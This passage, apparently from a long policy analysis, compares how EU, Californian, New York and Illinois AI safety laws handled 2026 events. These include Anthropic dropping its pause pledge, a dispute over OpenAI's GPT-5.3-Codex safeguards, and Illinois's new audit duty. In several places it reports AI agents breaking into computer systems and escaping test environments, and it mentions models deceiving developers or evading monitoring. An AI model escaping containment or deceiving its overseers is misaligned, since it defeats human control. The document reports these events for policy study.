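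The Commission's later questions are the clearest case in the three jurisdictions of officials acting on particular companies' conduct. OpenAI and Anthropic had told the Commission about their models' break-ins before disclosing them publicly, officials said in The Indian Express' *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*. One official said the incidents showed why monitoring by developers is important. By October, the Commission's technology chief, Henna Virkkunen, had confirmed that it had sent requests to both companies and binding requests to several Chinese firms, according to the Swiss news site persoenlich.com's *KI-Angriffe*.

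In November the Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic for more information. According to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026), it asked how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU, and how the companies had changed their risk assessments and safeguards in response. It also asked about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor. Most of these questions are directly about the incidents, so no one has to infer their influence from timing or wording. But the Commission was applying rules that legislators had written before the incidents, and the break-ins were failures of control, not necessarily broken promises.

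The Commission was planning formal proceedings against both companies, possibly as early as December 2026, according to unnamed sources in Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes*. A spokesperson confirmed only the requests for information. The legal outcome is uncertain because the Act exempts some research, and the agents escaped during tests, not while serving customers. Bloomberg's sources suggested that the Commission could instead treat the incidents as a failure to assess risk during internal research.

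Campaigners, too, now cite incidents mainly to demand enforcement. Before the Commission's powers took effect, researchers and civil society groups urged it in a letter to use them "with confidence and resolve", as Soares reports. Chloé Touzet of SaferAI, one of the organisations behind the letter, expected the first three to six months to shape enforcement for years. In November, according to Uuk, The Future Society and two other groups cited attacks by AI systems on European computer systems and called for every available step, up to fines and the removal of models from the market. Two members of the European Parliament and the computer scientist Stuart Russell joined the call. Campaigners in 2023 had cited social media and the dismissal of a chief executive, but three years later they could cite incidents involving the models themselves, and the Commission had legal powers to act on them.

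### One late safety report under three laws

Suppose a company with annual revenue of €10 billion delivers one safety report late. It is the company's first violation, and nobody is hurt. The maximum European penalty is the higher of €15 million and 3% of the previous year's worldwide turnover, which here is €300 million. The maximum American penalties do not rise with revenue.

| | European Union | California | New York, from 2027 |
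|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum fine, first violation | €300 million | $1 million | $1 million |
| Share of annual revenue | 3% | 0.01% | 0.01% |
| Maximum fine, later violation | €300 million | $1 million | $3 million |
| Who must receive the report on time | The AI Office, if the company signed the Code | The public | The public |

Ignoring exchange rates, the European maximum is 300 times the American one. The gap grows with revenue, so a firm with 100 billion in revenue would risk a fine of €3 billion in Europe but only $1 million for a first violation in California or New York. The fixed amount of €15 million matters only for companies with revenue below €500 million, which the two American laws exempt from their fines.

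The Commission would be very unlikely to impose a fine near €300 million. It must keep the fine proportionate and consider how serious the infringement was, how long it lasted, and any commitments the company made under the Code. The company can respond to the Commission's preliminary findings before any decision, and the EU's Court of Justice can cancel, reduce or increase the fine.

It is also less certain in Europe that the company has done anything punishable. The Commission can fine a provider only for an intentional or negligent infringement, while California's penalty does not depend on whether the developer knew about the deadline. Because the Code is not itself the law, a signatory that assessed its model's risks properly but sent the report to the AI Office late could argue that it had met its duties under Article 55. If the company had not signed the Code and the AI Office had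 not asked for its documentation, there might be no late report. California's Attorney General would have a simpler case, since the law there requires publication by the day of release and anyone can check the date.

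## The case that disclosure is not enough: later lapses and the push for audits

Anyone can prove that a report was late by comparing two dates. It is harder to prove a lapse when a developer publishes on time but promises little, or rewrites a promise before it has to keep it. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act both leave developers to write their own safety frameworks. Critics of that approach gained two new examples in February 2026, and that summer Illinois became the first state to require developers to hire outside auditors to check their compliance.

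### Promises that the developer can rewrite

Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), an advocacy group, set out the criticism in November 2025 in *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard*. The group called the law a good first step but argued that Congress should not copy it. Its two main objections require different remedies.

One objection is that nobody verifies compliance. The state has to rely on press reports, whistleblowers and the Attorney General's suspicions, so ARI expected the law to be enforced only in "fairly egregious cases". Audits could help verify compliance.

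ARI also objected that SB 53 sets no minimum standard, a problem that audits would not fix. A company that considers catastrophic risks unimportant could publish a framework that amounts to doing nothing about them. It could drop a commitment "simply by publishing an updated policy". If it discovered that a model already in use posed a substantial catastrophic risk, SB 53 would not require it to reduce that risk.

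ARI preferred the version of the RAISE Act that New York's legislature first passed. New York has since adopted most of California's wording, so much of the objection now applies to New York's law too.

Stanford Law School's *California's "Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act" Gap Analysis* similarly concluded that SB 53 "merely provides disclosure of intentions". It rated the law against ten principles and found that it aligned with each only partially at best. The low scores exaggerate the problem, because the principles include the ownership of training data, which a law on catastrophic risk has little reason to cover. But the law also scored low on accountability, partly because it does not require audits, and that criticism is fair.

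In July 2026, the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or abandoned pledges to pause on their own if their models approached a danger threshold. Some had made the pledge depend on what competitors do. Seven outside reviewers graded nine companies on 37 indicators. Anthropic received the highest grade, a C+, according to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow*.

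The grades are opinions, and the reviewers were hardly neutral about regulation. One of them, Sneha Revanur, founded Encode, which co-sponsored SB 53. Axios also notes that the institute has long campaigned for aggressive action on AI risk. The finding about pause pledges is more reliable than the grades because readers can check it against the companies' documents.

The same index contains some evidence for transparency laws. It found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI had published fuller frameworks as American and European deadlines approached. So the companies were disclosing more about their safety work while promising less restraint, and a law that regulates only disclosure allows them to do both.

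### Anthropic gives up its pledge to pause

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy had been the best-known example of such a pledge since September 2023. It committed Anthropic to pausing development and release if a model was about to reach a dangerous level of ability before the required safeguards were ready. Version 3.0, published on 24 February 2026, dropped this commitment.

Anthropic (2026) gave three reasons:

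- The thresholds had proved ambiguous. Its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but those tests didn't show that the risk was high either.
- Governments had moved slowly, and the political climate had turned against regulation.
- One company might be unable to meet the requirements for more capable models alone. Anthropic cited a RAND report that called protection against the most capable state hackers "currently not possible".

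Holden Karnofsky, who led the revision, gave another reason in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026). He wrote that Anthropic's leaders thought their models might well cross the higher thresholds within two years. He saw no plausible way to meet the security requirements for those thresholds by then without a pause, possibly lasting years, or something nearly as drastic. He thought a pause would be a mistake for Anthropic while others kept building. He also said, in a passage Gallagher quotes, that the old policy created "an enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems lack relevant capabilities", though he did not believe Anthropic had given in to it.

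This argument is serious because a pledge that gives a company an incentive to misjudge its own tests can make the public less safe. But it also confirms what critics of voluntary promises had predicted. The pledge required little of Anthropic while the higher thresholds were far away, and Anthropic dropped it as it approached them.

People disagree about how much Anthropic gave up. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, point out that the policy had always contained an escape clause. In the first version it covered only an extreme emergency. From the second version on, Anthropic could lower its safeguards if a rival had passed, or was about to pass, one of Anthropic's thresholds without equivalent protection. Anthropic also kept all its existing safeguards, including those against the use of its models to make chemical and biological weapons, and added a public report every three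 to six months on the overall risk from its models.

Williams and Freund at first disliked the change but concluded that it was better for Anthropic to be honest about its limits than to retain a commitment it would not honour. They still thought dropping the pledge made Anthropic more likely to release a model with unacceptable risks. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, reported that many outsiders who follow the company closely believed it had broken its commitments.

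Strictly speaking, Anthropic had rewritten its commitments. Nobody in this dispute has shown that it released a model in violation of the old pledge while that pledge was in force. But Karnofsky accepts that people could easily get the impression of a binding promise to pause, and that Anthropic was responsible for that impression. People who relied on it have reason to feel misled even if Anthropic never violated the pledge as written.

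### What SB 53 required of the change

Anthropic published the new policy less than eight weeks after SB 53 took effect. It published its reasons at the same time, so it would have met the law's requirement to publish and justify changes within 30 days.

SB 53's disclosure duty may not have applied when Anthropic deleted the pause pledge from its Responsible Scaling Policy. Anthropic calls that policy voluntary, and it had published a separate Frontier Compliance Framework shortly before SB 53 took effect. According to Gallagher, the second document is much thinner and defines levels of risk without attaching binding safeguards to them. If that document is Anthropic's framework for the purposes of the law, the company could legally have deleted the pledge without telling anyone, and the state could not have fined it for breaking the pledge.

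Anthropic says it meets the new laws through public documents "including" the compliance framework. That wording does not clearly exclude its older Responsible Scaling Policy. The Illinois law, which follows SB 53, defines a framework as "documented technical and organizational protocols to manage, assess, and mitigate catastrophic risks", and the policy seems to fit that description. A regulator could therefore argue that the law still covers a company's detailed promises even if the company also publishes a vaguer document.

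Even if that argument succeeded, the pledge would hold only until Anthropic changed it. SB 53 lets the state punish a developer for breaking a promise but not for withdrawing one. A developer that expects to miss its own standard therefore has a legal reason to lower it before that happens.

The revision supports Anthropic's 2025 warning to California's legislators about competitive pressure, but not its hope that the law would help. Gallagher reports that Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief scientist, told Time that the company could not make commitments alone while competitors were "blazing ahead". The law did not relieve that pressure because it does not require any competitor to pause.

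The changelog in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) lists four more revisions between April and July. These revisions don't necessarily weaken the policy, and some may improve it, but outsiders have to compare each version with the last to find out what the company still promises.

### GPT-5.3-Codex and a disputed sentence

OpenAI's case tests a different part of the law, the duty to follow a framework still in force. In early February 2026, OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model and the first it had classified as "High" for cybersecurity risk. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework requires special safeguards to keep models with that rating from misbehaving, for example by deceiving their developers or sabotaging safety research. *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the Midas Project accused OpenAI of violating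 SB 53 by releasing the model without these safeguards.

OpenAI said it was confident it had complied. It called the framework's wording "ambiguous" and said the safeguards were meant only for models that combine high cyber risk with long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for long periods. Its tests and internal experts had found no such autonomy in GPT-5.3-Codex. It had explained this reading of the framework in the safety report published with the model.

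The Midas Project replied that OpenAI had admitted it had no definitive way to measure long-range autonomy and relied on substitute tests, although an earlier and less advanced OpenAI model had already topped global benchmarks for completing tasks autonomously. It also said that OpenAI should have clarified any unclear wording before the release. Nathan Calvin of Encode said that the wording did not look ambiguous to him, and Gallagher reports that Steven Adler and Zvi Mowshowitz agreed.

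OpenAI's defence has a weakness even if its reading is right. OpenAI wrote the framework and chose when to release the model, so it could have amended the sentence and published its reasons before the release. Because it put the explanation in the safety report instead, readers could not tell whether it was clarifying an old rule or making a new one. If the rule was new, OpenAI arguably applied it to a model that the old rule would have stopped.

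SB 53's good-faith exception covers misleading statements but not a developer's failure to follow its framework. So the Attorney General could accept that OpenAI sincerely believed its interpretation and still argue that the company broke its own rule.

Nolan reports no official finding. In February 2026 the Attorney General's office said it was committed to enforcing the law but would neither confirm nor deny an investigation. The release therefore remains an alleged violation. This account does not show that the law failed, since a prosecutor needs time to build a case.

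Google faced a similar complaint that month. On 12 February it released an updated "Deep Think" mode for Gemini 3, which scored 84.6% on a test of abstract reasoning, compared with 31.1% for Gemini 3 Pro. In its framework, Google promises to run new evaluations after a material increase in performance. Gallagher reports that a spokesperson first said the existing evaluations applied because the mode ran on the older model, and later said that Google had run additional evaluations. A week later, Google released Gemini 3.1 Pro with its own model card.

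Gallagher infers that the public had been using the new model for seven days before Google disclosed it. The timing makes that plausible, but the scores and dates don't prove it, because longer reasoning can also raise a model's score. An auditor with access to Google's records could have settled the question quickly.

### What the Illinois law adds

Illinois adopted that remedy in SB 315, which Governor JB Pritzker signed on 6 July 2026. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* copies its thresholds and most of its duties from California and New York. From 2028, a large frontier developer must also hire an independent auditor every year. The process works as follows:

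1. The developer chooses an auditor with experience of frontier AI safety. Neither may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee may not depend on the result.
2. The auditor gets access to all the material reasonably needed, including unredacted versions of the published documents. The developer may insist that the auditor read sensitive files on its premises and take no copies.
3. The auditor reports whether the developer has substantially complied with the law's publication and framework duties, describes any material deviations and the reasons for them, and assesses the developer's internal controls.
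4. Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer publishes a summary and a redacted copy, and sends the redacted copy to the state.

Because the law also makes developers comply with their own frameworks, an auditor would have to consider a dispute like the one over GPT-5.3-Codex. The public would learn which company had broken which rule, unless the developer could justify redacting that information. But an annual audit may come months after a release, so it can expose violations more easily than it can prevent them.

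The audit would not have prevented Anthropic from changing its pause pledge. Illinois has the same 30-day rule as California for changes to a framework, so an auditor would have recorded that Anthropic changed its policy openly. Gallagher makes a similar point about the compliance framework. She thinks Anthropic wrote it to be easy to satisfy, so the company could probably pass an audit on it. Audits answer ARI's first objection but mostly don't answer the second.

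A developer that fails to arrange an audit or follow its own framework faces the same maximum fines as in New York. It can satisfy the law by following a federal rule instead, but only if Illinois designates that rule and the rule requires equivalent audits. This is much stricter than the exemption OpenAI requested from California in 2025.

### Whether lapses produced the audit duty

The February cases could have had some influence on SB 315, which its sponsors announced on 13 May. But the idea of audits came before Anthropic's revision and the Codex complaint, since ARI noted in November 2025 that Illinois legislators had introduced a bill with audits. The break-ins by AI agents played no part in the law's passage, because the House approved the bill by 110 votes to 0 on 27 May and Pritzker signed it before companies disclosed the break-ins later in July. The Future of Life Institute's index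 also appeared after the vote.

The sponsors did not name a lapse in their published statements. State Senator Mary Edly-Allen compared AI to the "Wild Wild West" and wanted safeguards before a "preventable catastrophe" happened, according to Illinois Senate Democrats' *Edly-Allen advances new AI safety measure to address catastrophic risks*. She also said legislators should not repeat their hands-off approach to social media, as Capitol News Illinois' *Illinois lawmakers pass landmark AI accountability bill* reports. Encode's coalition had made the same comparison in California.

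Supporters outside the legislature came closer to citing the companies' record. Scott Wisor of the Secure AI Project said that "the AI companies grade their own homework", in WIRED's *Illinois Lawmakers Just Passed America's Strongest AI Safety Bill*. His complaint is about the system, and it would hold even if every company had graded itself fairly. *Bill Regulating Powerful AI Models Advances* (Schweikert, 2026) reports that Wisor's testimony cited the companies' own safety evaluations, in which three of them had said that their models could provide meaningful help in building a biological weapon. He relied on what companies had disclosed rather than what they had failed to disclose, as supporters of SB 53 had done.

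As in California, the sponsors had industry support to keep, since OpenAI and Anthropic both testified for the bill. Anthropic says in Illinois Senate Democrats' *Edly-Allen's landmark AI safety law to address catastrophic risks* that it was the first AI developer to back the bill. That fits its argument that no company can bear the burden of restraint alone, though the law would not have stopped Anthropic's own revision.

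OpenAI released a Frontier Governance Framework on the day the House voted. Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* describes it as a voluntary structure designed to match the three states' requirements. Like Anthropic, OpenAI now has one document written for the laws and another that predates them, and auditors will need to know which one applies.

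### After the break-ins

Officials cited the break-ins once they knew of them. In a 4 August letter to OpenAI from several states, the Iowa Attorney General (2026) criticised the company for failing to confirm that its test environment was isolated. That passage contains no request for audits or any new law.

The Hugging Face break-in fell outside SB 53's rules, as The Next Web reports, and Illinois had copied that gap. The Illinois definition of a critical safety incident, like New York's, covers a loss of control only if someone is hurt, and it excludes deception by a model during a test designed to provoke it. OpenAI's agents escaped during a test of hacking ability, so lawyers could dispute whether that exception applies.

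Two California bills, SB 813 on independent safety assessments and AB 1405 on AI auditors, became law on 9 September, after the disclosures. Legislators had introduced both in 2025, so the break-ins cannot have inspired the bills, but the break-ins may have made the final votes easier.

The two California laws address a weakness in the Illinois approach, which relies on auditors but creates no public body to license them. Before the final amendments, the Illinois Senate's Republican leader, John Curran, said he saw nothing in the bill to stop his next-door neighbour from acting as an auditor. Legislators then added rules on auditors' competence and conflicts of interest. An AI developer still decides whether its auditor meets those rules, at least until the state objects.

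### The case against audits

NetChoice, the Computer & Communications Industry Association and the Chamber of Progress called the Illinois requirement premature because there were no certified auditors, agreed methods or accepted safety standards, according to the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Show Your Work* (2026). TechNet warned that private firms would have to make "highly subjective determinations". State Representative Daniel Didech, the House sponsor, answered that specialist firms and large accounting companies could already do the work.

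Both sides are partly right, because an audit involves two kinds of question. An accounting firm can check whether a developer ran a test on the promised date and whether the right manager approved the release, but it is less able to judge whether the test properly measured a dangerous ability. The NYU centre calls the Illinois audit relatively modest because it mostly concerns the first kind of question, and thinks the delay until 2028 gives auditors time to prepare. Even so, someone will have to interpret phrases like OpenAI's "in conjunction with", and the critics are right that there is no professional standard yet for doing so.

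Cost is a weaker objection, because the audit duty applies only to companies with more than $500 million in revenue, which can afford lawyers. Jeremy Kudon of the American Innovators Network, a coalition of start-ups, called audits an "expensive requirement" for companies with few or no lawyers. He had a stronger point when he warned that a small company adapting a very large open model might count as a frontier developer, because the law includes the computing power used to train the original, but such a company's revenue would still be too low for the audit duty to apply.

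The audit fee is probably small compared with the largest developers' other safety costs. Quiroz-Gutierrez reports that OpenAI said tightening security around its tests and training had caused "great cost and delays to frontier research".

A more worrying possibility is that auditors will come to depend on the companies they check. The Illinois rules against shared ownership and result-based fees help, but the developer still selects and pays the auditor, which may hope to be hired again the next year. Auditors will also have few other customers. According to CSIS, as of May 2026 the research group Epoch AI had identified only three models above the computing threshold, from two companies. The true number is probably higher, since developers don't always publish their training figures, but an auditor that loses one client for being strict could still lose much of its business.

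Gallagher accepts the case for audits but says they accomplish little if "the standards being audited against are hollow". For example, the NYU centre says nobody can meaningfully audit a company's statement that it "may also solicit external expert input". A company that faces an audit has another reason to write such sentences. Gallagher prefers the model used in financial accounting, in which an independent board, rather than the audited company, writes the rules and a federal regulator oversees the board.

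Financial accounting rules describe transactions that accountants understand well, while AI safety tests are much less settled. Gallagher reports Dean Ball's argument that the technology is changing too fast for legislators to define the best standards, and that SB 53's lack of prescription may be a strength. Karnofsky similarly argues that a rigid commitment in a company's policy helps only if its writers correctly predicted what would be useful. If they were wrong, staff may spend their time satisfying the rule instead of reducing the danger. Supporters of minimum standards therefore have to show both that companies write weak rules and that someone else can write better ones.

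The law firm Wilson Sonsini thinks the audit requirement may also make Illinois's law more vulnerable to a federal challenge than those of California and New York, which the federal government had not challenged at the time. If a court struck down the requirement, Illinois would be left with much the same disclosure rules as the other two states.

Defenders of the transparency laws can also argue that the laws need more time. OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex about five weeks after SB 53 took effect, and the Midas Project could make its complaint only because OpenAI had published both the framework and the safety report. If California won a case over that release, other developers would learn, without a new law, that unclear wording does not protect them.

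Jonathan Iwry of the Wharton Accountable AI Lab told Schweikert that the real question was whether modest laws would lead to stronger ones or become the long-term norm. Waiting makes more sense for detailed safety standards, which legislators could easily get wrong, than for audits, which leave each company's standards as they are. The Illinois timetable already allows for some delay, since SB 53 will have been in force for two years when the Illinois audit duty begins in January 2028.
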